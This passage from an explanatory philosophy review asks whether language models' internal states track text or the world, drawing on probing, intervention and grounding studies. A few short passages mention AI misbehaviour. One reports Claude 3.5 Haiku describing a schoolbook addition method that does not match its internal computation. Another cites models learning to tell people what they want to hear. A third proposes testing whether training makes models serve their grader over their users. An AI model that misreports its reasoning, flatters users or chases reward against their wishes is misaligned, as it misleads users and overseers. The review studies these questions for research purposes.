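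The thought about the watery stuff is distal because it concerns lakes and rain. But Oscar and Twin Oscar could both have it, even though it would pick out a different liquid for each.

It is less clear whether every duplicate could share this thought. Joseph Levine suggests that Swampman could think of a watery substance even if he could not think of water. Lalor replies that people can imagine a watery substance only if they can refer to something they could use to specify it, such as water, hydrogen and oxygen, or a clear liquid. He thinks such reference requires a causal connection with the actual world, which Swampman lacks when he first appears. Millikan would leave the whole left-hand column empty, since she thinks Swampman has no thoughts at all.

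In both rows, an example's column depends on its wording. "My retina" and "the stuff around here" identify things by their relation to the thinker, while "this very retina" and "H2O" refer to a particular object or substance. We can use either kind of wording for things near or far.

### What survives of the match

Some of the original similarities are real. Many proximal rules can serve one distal rule, but this pattern is too common to show much, since many recipes can produce the same cake. What happens inside an animal also combines with its surroundings to produce a distal result, but the internal part is a disposition rather than a rule.

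Millikan's narrow and wide dispositions are therefore the closest match to narrow and broad. Exact duplicates share their narrow dispositions, while their wide dispositions also depend on their surroundings. If rules depend on history, as Millikan argues, then proximal and distal rules are both broad, and neither intensions nor extensions are specifically narrow or broad. Someone who knew how a system would respond to every possible input would know all its narrow dispositions but not its rules, even those about the input itself.

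## What have experiments shown about what neural networks' internal states track?

A *neural network* is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Researchers can record and change every number inside an artificial neural network, whereas nobody can record everything that happens inside a hoverfly. We can therefore learn much more about a network's dispositions than about an animal's, but it is harder to find out what the network's internal states track.

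### Near and far for a language model

A language model receives a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. These are the near end of the chain, the model's counterpart of the image on a hoverfly's retina. The next links are the people and processes that produced the text, such as a French journalist, a translator or a program that writes weather reports. The things the text is about, such as the city of Paris, are further away still.

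When a model processes the word "Paris", an internal state could therefore track:

- which other words tend to appear near "Paris"
- what writers say about Paris
- where Paris is

For well-known facts, what is true, what most writers believe and what they say match so closely that one internal state can carry information about all three. If most writers believed something false, a state that tracked what they say would not match the facts.

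### Probing and intervention

As text passes through a model's layers, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. To build a *probe*, researchers run many examples through the model, record the activations and fit a simple formula that uses them to predict a property of each example, such as a city's latitude. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the probe also works on new examples, the activations carry information about that property.

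*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that a network may not use the information a probe finds in its activations. An *intervention* tests whether it does. Researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, let the network continue from there, and check whether its output changes to match.

Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) connects probing and intervention with two principles from philosophical theories of content. Probing applies the *information principle*, which says that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those during training. Intervention applies the *use principle*, which says that what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to. Chalmers reports that few philosophers think either principle is enough by itself. The information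 principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves several candidates for what a state represents.

### Othello

The clearest results come from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. They represented each move as one of 60 tokens and gave the model no information about the rules or about which squares are next to each other.

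The main training set contained 20 million games in which a program had picked legal moves at random. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues left out every game that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. A model trained on the rest had an error rate of 0.02%.

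They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but more complex, nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time, so the probes were not simply computing the board from traces of the moves.

In the interventions, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's most probable predictions, and counted both illegal moves on the model's list and legal moves missing from it as errors. The average was 0.12 errors per board. Each illegal move on the list also leaves out a legal one and so counts as two errors, which makes this about one wrong move in every 17 boards. Without the intervention,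 the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the colour of each Othello disc. The network linearly represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time, while one for "black", "white" or "empty" never got above 75%. The same internal state therefore corresponds to a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next.

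This discovery made the intervention much simpler. If *x* is the network's activations at some layer and *d* is the direction in which the probe's answer moves towards "mine", it is enough to compute

new activations = *x* + α*d*

where α sets the strength of the change. Adding this one direction at each layer gave 0.10 errors per board, about as few as the original method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, and the predictions then had 0.02 errors.

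These experiments exclude the possibility that the model only memorised games, and that its information about the board is idle. They do not exclude the possibility that its states are about the list of moves. The moves fully determine the board, so two descriptions are true in exactly the same games:

- There is a white disc on E6.
- The moves so far are among those that leave a white disc on E6.

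No probe could show whether the network combines information about separate squares according to the rules or matches whole games with next moves. To help answer this, Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal states to correspond to boards that no legal game could reach. Its predictions still fitted those boards, with an average of 0.06 errors, so the network seems to combine information about separate squares.

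Othello-GPT could not have tracked much outside the text. A program generated its 20 million training games by keeping track of the position and printing the moves, with no physical board or discs. The experiment shows that a network can recover a hidden state behind a sequence of tokens, but it doesn't test whether a network can track a physical object.

### When does a state count as a representation?

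Machine learning researchers often call any internal activity a "representation", which would make it trivial that Othello-GPT has them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a stricter standard. An internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways that relate to the feature, meaning that small changes in circumstances do not disrupt the behaviour.
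- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The first condition uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If a disc on a square is equally likely to be mine or yours, the uncertainty about its owner is 1 bit. An internal state that always matches the owner leaves no uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit of information about the owner, while a state unrelated to the owner carries none.

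Such information is very common, so the other conditions largely determine what counts as a representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink that the printer used, but someone who navigates with it does nothing that relates to the ink. If she used the map to soak up spilled milk, she would not be exploiting its information about streets. Unlike Shea, Yetman does not tie representation to success, so the map still represents the streets even if its user always holds it the wrong way round and reliably gets lost.

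Othello-GPT plausibly meets all four conditions. Its states carry information about the discs, its predictions are almost always legal, and changing the states changes the predictions accordingly. But it meets the conditions equally well whether the feature is "this disc is mine" or "the moves so far leave this disc mine". Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent features of text or of the wider world, so the account can establish that a state represents something without settling how far away that thing is.

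### Maps and timelines

Unlike an Othello position, a city's location is a fact about the physical world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of such facts in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places around the world and fitted linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and also fitted probes to predict the death years of 37,539 historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of news headlines.

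They measured success by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for death years and 0.75 for headlines, but only 0.36 for places in New York. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

Gurnee and Tegmark describe a rival explanation, that the model might record only which country a place is in. A probe could then predict latitude by giving each country a weight equal to its average latitude, so the countries' positions would be stored in the probe, not the model. Marseille and Lille, which are about 7° apart, would both come out at about 46° north.

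To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes to data that left out one country at a time. For each place in the missing country, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. For the largest model, this share averaged 7% when the country was included in the data and 16% when it was left out, where chance would give 50%. The probes tended to put missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned the feature itself, but accept that a hierarchy of regions larger or smaller than countries could produce the same result. Leaving out a century made almost no difference to the predicted death years.

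They also tested whether the model uses this information, but mainly for time. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they found a single unit whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences of the form "this book by this author was written in 19" and held the unit's activity at different levels. This changed the decade the model predicted for the song, film and book they tried, which shows that the model sometimes uses information about time. The output is still text, however, so a state that tracked only what writers say about dates could have had the same effect.

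### How much of the map is in the words?

In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) takes both the Othello and Llama-2 results to show that a model's activations contain a world model and that tokens are only the interface. A comparison in Barenholtz's *World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives a reason to separate the two cases.

Barenholtz repeated the map experiment with *static word vectors*, which give each word a fixed list of numbers summarising which other words it tends to appear with. To represent a name of several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors, so no network processed the name. Another version used one vector for each Wikipedia article, so places that share a name had separate vectors. The table compares both versions with two language models on the same held-out places and people. The distances and years are median errors.

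| What the probe uses | R² for latitude and longitude | Error in location | R² for year of death | Error in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

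Much of the apparent map can therefore be recovered from word associations alone. Some of these associations are not themselves geographical. The vectors for names of places further east are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while the vectors for places further west are closer to those for the names of American universities.

Most of the language models' advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Always guessing the average position of a place's country gives an R² of 0.96 or more. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true latitudes was only 0.35. The apparent world map largely reflects how well the models sort names into countries, which is close to the rival explanation that Gurnee and Tegmark had worried about.

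Two details favour the language models, though. Pythia matches the Wikipedia vectors on R², but its median error is less than half theirs. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear formula could predict from the country, a new probe could still order places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing what the static vectors add beyond the country reduced these only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the activations contain some geographical detail within countries that the original probe largely missed.

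Another test left whole continents out of the probes' training data. All the probes then did worse than always guessing the average, including Llama-2's. The models could still have maps, because a linear probe can extend only a flat one. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) suggests that models represent longitude non-linearly. If a model's internal map is curved, as the Earth is, a probe fitted to four continents could misplace the fifth even if the map were accurate.

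Barenholtz ran similar comparisons for claims about inner states. Given a sentence about pain and a carefully matched sentence about something else, static vectors would rank the pain sentence higher about 85 to 88% of the time, compared with 91 to 100% for 25 language models. They also assigned stories to the right one of twelve emotions 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, although the stories never named the emotion. Stories about grief, for example, share vocabulary with each other. Static vectors were much worse at telling pain from intense pleasant experiences, which the language models could do.

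The results show that accurate decoding is not enough to tell whether a model's states track a pattern in the world or one in the text. They do not show that the states are only about words, and Barenholtz does not claim otherwise. The largest model compared has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than current systems, and probing results cannot rebut evidence from interventions.

### Why the text has the pattern

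In language models, the activations for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, and those for historical years lie along a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace these patterns to the statistics of text in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They found that how often two months appear together in text depends almost entirely on the time between them, and they proved that a model which learns from such statistics will arrange the months in a circle.

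A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Give month number *n* two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of 30*n* degrees. The similarity of months *m* and *n* is then

cos(30*m*) cos(30*n*) + sin(30*m*) sin(30*n*) = cos(30(*m* − *n*))

The similarity between two months depends only on the gap between them. December is as similar to January as January is to February, matching the statistics. Real models also contain waves with shorter periods, which bend the circle slightly.

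The circle may reflect something about the world as well as the text. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appear together, the circle largely survived. They explain this by a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects how often many other words appear. Words for snow or harvests, for example, appear more often with some months than with others, so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to recover the months' order.

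The seasons therefore help explain the pattern in the text. Location presumably plays the same role for the map, since nearby places share languages, institutions and spelling habits partly because they are near each other. This is the distality problem again, with words in place of light. Finding that a network's states track a pattern in the text doesn't rule out that they also track the features of the world that help produce it.

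Barenholtz suggests a better test, which would use items whose described location differs from the one implied by their names and the words that usually appear near them. In a passage about Paris, Texas, for example, the probe would put the town in France if the model's state followed the name, and in Texas if it followed the description. Even if the probe put the town in Texas, that would show only that the model can use one part of a text to correct for another.

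### The same thing in other languages and in pictures

Some internal states of language models stay the same while the input changes, as a toad's response to a worm does at different distances. In 2025, for example, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They split its activity into *features*, patterns that they could label by looking at the texts in which each one is active. Of the 27 features in the groups they identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three languages, although only 10 had a strong enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three computations.

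The researchers also replaced the model's features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question was in. When they instead replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. The first replacement required the new features to be about six times their normal strength, so the features probably capture only part of the mechanism.

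The shared features were mostly in the middle layers, with more language-specific ones near the input and output. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar arrangement, in which a small set of features in the final layers helps determine the output language. Intervening on these features can suppress one language and substitute another.

Chalmers discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and photographs of it. When researchers amplified the feature, the model kept talking about the bridge. Both the information principle and the use principle therefore support the claim that the feature represents the bridge. But it was also sometimes active for other bridges, so it is less specific than its label suggests.

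Such results exclude the simplest proximal reading, on which a feature tracks one particular word, because "small", "petit" and "小" have no tokens in common and a photograph contains no words. But if this stability is like perceptual constancy, Balthazar's objection that a stable response must depend on something in the stimulus applies here too. Translations of a word tend to have neighbours that are translations of each other, and many pictures come with captions, so a feature could track this complicated pattern in the training data. The bridge is a particular object, which makes it closer to the worm, but "small" does not name one, so a feature that stays active across its translations might track a shared meaning and not any one thing in the world.

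The constancy is also incomplete. Gurnee and Tegmark found that their probes became less accurate when names were written entirely in capitals or preceded by ten random tokens, even though the names still referred to the same places. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues observe that when a question combines several facts, a model may answer it correctly in English but fail in another language, and they ask whether the facts are missing or just inaccessible. A feature that recurs in several languages may also not have the same function in all of them, so *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies translation in two Google models, treats this as a separate question to be tested by intervention.

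### Shortcuts

Even Othello-GPT does not always compute legal moves from its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which probes decoded all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the model had the legal moves right. If the model computed the moves from the board, the board should be correct at an earlier layer. But from about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct first, and this became more common towards the end.

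Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so simpler clues may be enough. The board still had some influence, since interventions on 1,000 late positions changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors per board. The model seems to have several parallel mechanisms, only some of which use the whole board.

A system that uses a shortcut of this kind may still be tracking something distant. The male hoverfly's formula is also a shortcut, and he uses it to catch females. But shortcuts limit what we can infer from good performance. A model that predicts legal moves perfectly in the last ten turns may be relying on clues that would fail in the first ten.

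Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found another set of shortcuts. One part of the model estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used something like a memorised table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1, which did not match what had happened inside it.

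Yet the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text without a plus sign, such as lists of references where the model had to predict the year of a journal's volume 36. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

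## What could make an AI system's internal states about the outside world?

Many language models have learned only from text, so it is not obvious how their internal states could be about anything other than text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) illustrated the worry with a story. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. Its answers may be sensible, but it has never come across a coconut, and nothing seems to connect its signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

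Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same difficulty for language models, which compute with vectors, or lists of numbers. They ask how a vector could be about something in the world without people having to interpret it. The three main proposals are that training selected internal states because they track the world, that relations among internal states mirror relations among things, and that models inherit reference from the people whose words they learned. None of these implies that a model is conscious or understands what it writes.

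### Training as selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer with a version of teleosemantics. On their account, an internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a selection process kept the state for that reason.

Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because what people write about coconuts depends partly on what coconuts are like. Most people know of enriched uranium only through words and pictures, yet their thoughts are about uranium. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people constantly write about absent, future and fictional things, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But text can still carry general information. For example, sentences about coconuts growing on palms are common because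 coconuts grow on palms.

The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next token, from any *ultimate* functions it performs by predicting tokens. Describing the world accurately could be an ultimate function. The distinction resembles Millikan's between proximal and distal rules, since a male hoverfly follows a formula for turning in order to catch a female.

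Their main argument concerns *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the preferred answer − gain of the rejected answer))

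An answer's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its probability before this training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The probability of "Canberra", the preferred answer, rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and that of "Sydney" falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The gains are log 2 and −log 2. If β is 1, σ gives 0.8, and the loss is about 0.22, down from 0.69 at the start.

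Internal states that help produce the preferred answers survive this process. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they survive because they carry information about the world, and that they therefore have the purpose of carrying it. A state can have this purpose and fail to achieve it, so even a model that sometimes makes things up can have states about the world.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that post-training, a relatively minor procedure, should determine whether a model's states have content, when models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Simple animals have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive output without having any. Biology supports them, since feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal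 flew, and gained a new purpose when selection began to preserve them for flight. Similarly, post-training could give a new purpose to states that first formed for predicting words.

### What the judges reward

The loss formula contains the probabilities of two answers and nothing about Australia. The world affects the loss only through the judge's choice. If the judge believes that Sydney is the capital, training pushes the model towards "Sydney" as hard as it would towards the right answer. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) acknowledge that models learn to predict text and then to tell people what they want to hear, so there is no direct pressure on them to represent the truth. The paper still holds that training is a selection process of the kind teleosemantic theories require.

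Here the distality problem concerns the model's output. Training may have selected states for tracking the facts, or only for tracking what judges approve of. One reply is that approval is just how this kind of selection works. A frog benefits from snapping only if it digests the fly, but nobody concludes that the frog's internal state represents digestion. We ask what usually made snapping worthwhile, and it was the fly. So we should also ask what usually made judges approve of a model's answer.

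Suppose one dog breeder takes young dogs into the field and breeds from those that find birds. Although the breeder does all the selecting, the dogs' sense of smell acquires the purpose of finding birds, because that is why the breeder kept them. Another breeder chooses whichever dogs look most alert, which gives their sense of smell no such purpose. A judge who checks a model's answers against reliable sources is like the first breeder, and one who picks whatever sounds more confident is like the second. Training could therefore give a model states about the world on some topics and not on others. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the argument to areas where preference training emphasised accuracy.

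Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that teleosemantics became credible through examples like frogs, which go hungry when their detectors fail. A language model does not go hungry, and its selection history is connected with the world through human raters. The first breeder shows that such an indirect connection is not a problem in itself. But that breeder watches the dogs find birds, while raters mostly read answers, so the model's connection with the world is only as good as the raters' knowledge. Cojocariu also makes a stronger claim, that grounding is something organisms achieve in experience before they have language, as a cat does when it tracks a mouse. If that is right, no training on text would be enough, even with raters who never made a mistake, so the claim needs its own defence.

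### Graders and users

In ordinary training, the behaviour that earns a high score is usually also what users want, so a model's past behaviour doesn't show which of the two it aims for. To find out, researchers could take versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a grader scores a model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They would convince each version that its grader rewards one behaviour and its users want another, then observe which it chooses.

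If later versions more often did what the grader rewarded when users wanted something else, training would seem to have strengthened a disposition to do whatever earns a high score. That disposition would not settle what the model's states are for, but we would expect it if the grader's approval, rather than the users' wishes, explained which states survived.

Even then, the model's states would not have to be about something proximal. What a grader wants is also a fact about the world outside the model, which the model can learn about only through text. A model that seeks high scores may therefore have states with distal content, but that content would be about its grader instead of the things its users care about. Whether a state's content is distal is a separate question from whether developers intended that content.

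People might also have no word for what a state represents. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the unusual training of these models could give their states partly or wholly "alien" contents. For example, a state might track a mixture of whether a claim is true and how easily a rater could confirm it.

### Predicting text

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in some domains, without any judges. Suppose a body of text expresses each of 1,000 facts using the same 1,000 forms of words. A model that memorised every sentence would have to store a million items, while one that stored the facts and the forms separately would need only 2,000. Because the second method is more efficient, training should favour states that track the facts behind the sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, whose internal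 record of the board helps it to predict legal moves.

But tracking the world would then be a means of predicting words. Under Neander's rule for perception, a state represents the distant cause when responding to the signal is a means of responding to that cause. In pre-training, the order is reversed, so under a similar rule the state would represent the words. Consumer theories face the same problem, because a prediction succeeds when it matches what the writer wrote. If a model predicts "Canberra" and the writer wrote "Sydney", the prediction fails, even though Canberra is the capital. Williams likewise concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable text, because the training never penalises a continuation for being false.

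But a system whose final task is about words might still use facts to do it. In Williams's example, a model has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. It might first retrieve a country's real capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth. If the same internal state helped the model continue texts by both careful and careless writers, its match with the actual capital might explain its usefulness better than its match with any one writer's words. Another possible explanation is that it matched what most writers say. This alternative doesn't arise for Othello-GPT, because its training games contain no illegal moves, but ordinary text is full of mistakes.

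Giving a system a camera or a robot body does not automatically make its internal states about the outside world. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Its training rewards correct matches and perhaps nothing further out in the world. In a robot called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a separate controller, but the robot's failures never change the language model, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic about recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception with action. What the training rewards still matters. A robot rewarded for copying recorded movements succeeds by matching the recording, but if it is rewarded for picking up a cup, the real cup is part of what explains why training kept the robot's internal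 states.

### Models without a past

A theory that relies on selection must account for duplicates with different histories. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a "Swamp LLM", a computer version of Davidson's Swampman. It is an untrained model whose *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds, were set at random but happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the Swamp LLM's states have no content, because no selection has given them a purpose and nothing makes some of its answers successes and others failures.

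In a second case, a model has only pre-training but ends up by chance with the same parameters as a model that has also had preference training. On their view, its states have whatever content pre-training can provide but lack the content that the other model's states get from the judges in its preference training. The two models respond identically to every prompt, and no probe or intervention could reveal the difference.

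Such coincidences will not happen. Even if each of 100 billion parameters had only two possible values, the chance of a match would be one in a number with about 30 billion digits. A copy of a trained model is different because its parameters result from the original's training, much as offspring inherit genes that selection preserved in their ancestors. These imaginary cases still test the theory, and people who think Swampman has thoughts will probably also reject what the theory implies about Swamp LLM.

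Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that a theory which relies only on evolution will have trouble with language models, which did not evolve. They favour Shea's view that learning from feedback can also establish content. For Shea, Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he learns from success and failure. A trained language model is better placed than a new Swampman because feedback has already shaped its states.

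Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a little further training would start to give Swamp LLM content. But Swampman begins learning at once, whereas a model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it. Swamp LLM could therefore answer questions for years without any selection among its states.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that what a model learns within a single prompt may also establish purposes. They cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), in which a model saw a few colour words paired with amounts of red, green and blue and then had to give the amounts for other words. The right answer depends on the colours themselves. But it is harder to see where selection happens in this case, because nothing in the prompt keeps or discards an internal state according to whether it succeeded.

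### Structures that match

The second proposal starts from resemblance. A *structural correspondence* pairs internal states with things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. Williams's example is place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of connections among the cells mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. In some models of navigation, the rat's brain uses this pattern to find the shortest route to a goal.

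Language models contain similar correspondences. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the internal activity that colour words produce in three models with a standard chart of how similar colours look to people. They found a modest but statistically significant match, although the models had learned only from text. So the octopus's internal states might be about the outside world, because a system could mirror relations among colours without ever seeing one.

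Structure alone, however, is not enough to make internal states about the outside world, because any structure corresponds to many things. For example, language models arrange the months in a circle. If we move every label one place round the circle, so that January's point stands for February, all the gaps between months stay the same. There are twelve such rotations, each with a mirror image, so 24 ways of pairing points with months fit equally well. Relations with words like "snow" would exclude most of these pairings, but they only connect the months to other words, not to the outside world.

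Williams therefore sets two further conditions. The first, *causal sensitivity*, requires the system's processing to depend on the internal relations in question. If neurons differed in colour, their colours might happen to match some pattern in the world, but the match would fail this condition because nothing in the brain responds to neurons' colours.

Williams finds suggestive evidence for this condition in work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024). They found that when a model names the capital of Poland, some of its layers add a particular vector, which changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". They then added the same vector while the model was processing other countries:

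- activity for "China" + vector → "Beijing"
- activity for "Somalia" + vector → "Mogadishu"

The intervention often raised the right city's rank without making it the top answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. At least some of the model's processing may therefore depend on a relation between vectors that corresponds to the relation between a country and its capital.

The second condition, *success relevance*, is that the system's success must depend on how well its internal structure matches the structure in the world. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not explain how the frog catches flies.

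What counts as success depends on the task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. To decide which task a model has, Williams looks at its training. Pre-training rewards probable text, while human feedback can reward answers for being true. The structural proposal therefore relies on the selection proposal to address the distality problem. Structure may explain how a state carries detailed information about capitals, but training history has to determine whether the state is about capitals or sentences.

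Williams also proposes an experiment in which researchers alter a model's internal states to match either countries' real capitals or how often cities and countries appear together in text, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Australia, for example, may appear more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. In a similar experiment, Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed two models' internal states for cities away from the cities' true locations, and the models became much worse at naming the right country. But they did not test a rival structure based on patterns in the text, and they judged the models by whether their answers were true, although the models had only learned to predict text.

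Even the full experiment might show less than it seems to. Suppose that raters have trained a model to give true answers, but its states pair Australia with Sydney, as much text does. If an experimenter makes them pair Australia with Canberra, and the model uses these states to answer questions, its answers will improve. That result is almost guaranteed when success is defined as giving true answers, even if the states formed by copying patterns in text. The experiment would be more informative for a model with only pre-training. If the model predicted text better when its states matched the real capitals than when they matched the patterns in the text, the best explanation might be that it uses facts about capitals to predict words.

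Some researchers treat agreement between models as evidence that their internal states are about the outside world. Huh and colleagues (2024) found that as models become larger and better, they increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, even when some process text and others pictures. Their "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is that the models are approaching the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren reply that such agreement does not determine what any of the states represent. A state can correlate with an object, with nearer causes and with whatever produces errors, and two models can agree even if it is uncertain for both which of these their states represent.

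Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though more local ones remained.

### Reference inherited from speakers

The third proposal starts from the fact that people can refer to things they have never encountered. On Kripke's account of names, someone names a baby "Napoleon", and other people pick up the name and pass it on. A schoolchild today can refer to Napoleon because a chain of speakers connects her use of the name to that first use. She does not need to know enough about him to distinguish him from other generals.

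In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this kind of theory to language models. Rhee explains their point in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026): models receive words with a history of being used to refer, not bare strings of letters. The octopus's signals have such a history too, since islanders had used them to talk about coconuts. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already suggested in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that we can adapt theories like Kripke's to AI by removing the parts that apply only to human speakers.

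The proposal works best for names. If a model writes that Giuseppe Peano was an Italian mathematician, it is natural to say that the sentence is about Peano and true. We don't have to check whether the model could recognise him, since most people who use his name couldn't either.

The main difficulty for this account is that Kripke requires a person who picks up a name to intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. In his example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. If language models have no intentions, they never meet Kripke's condition, and they would only be repeating names as a parrot does.

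Defenders could follow Cappelen and Dever and look for something that plays the same role as the intention. Training makes a model continue the existing use of a name, which might keep the name attached to its bearer. But a process that only happens to preserve a pattern would not be enough, because a photocopier preserves names too. If the purpose of the process is to preserve that use, the explanation again depends on training as selection.

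Even if the reply works, it shows only that a model's *words* refer. Speakers pass words to one another, but nobody used a particular pattern of activity in a network to refer to Peano before the model did. Such a pattern could still inherit reference indirectly if its role were to stand for the name "Peano", as a person's mental file on Peano does. But the chain of speakers does not explain what would give it that role. A model's sentence could therefore be about Peano even if nothing inside the model is. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead explain the meaning of a model's outputs by the content of its internal states.

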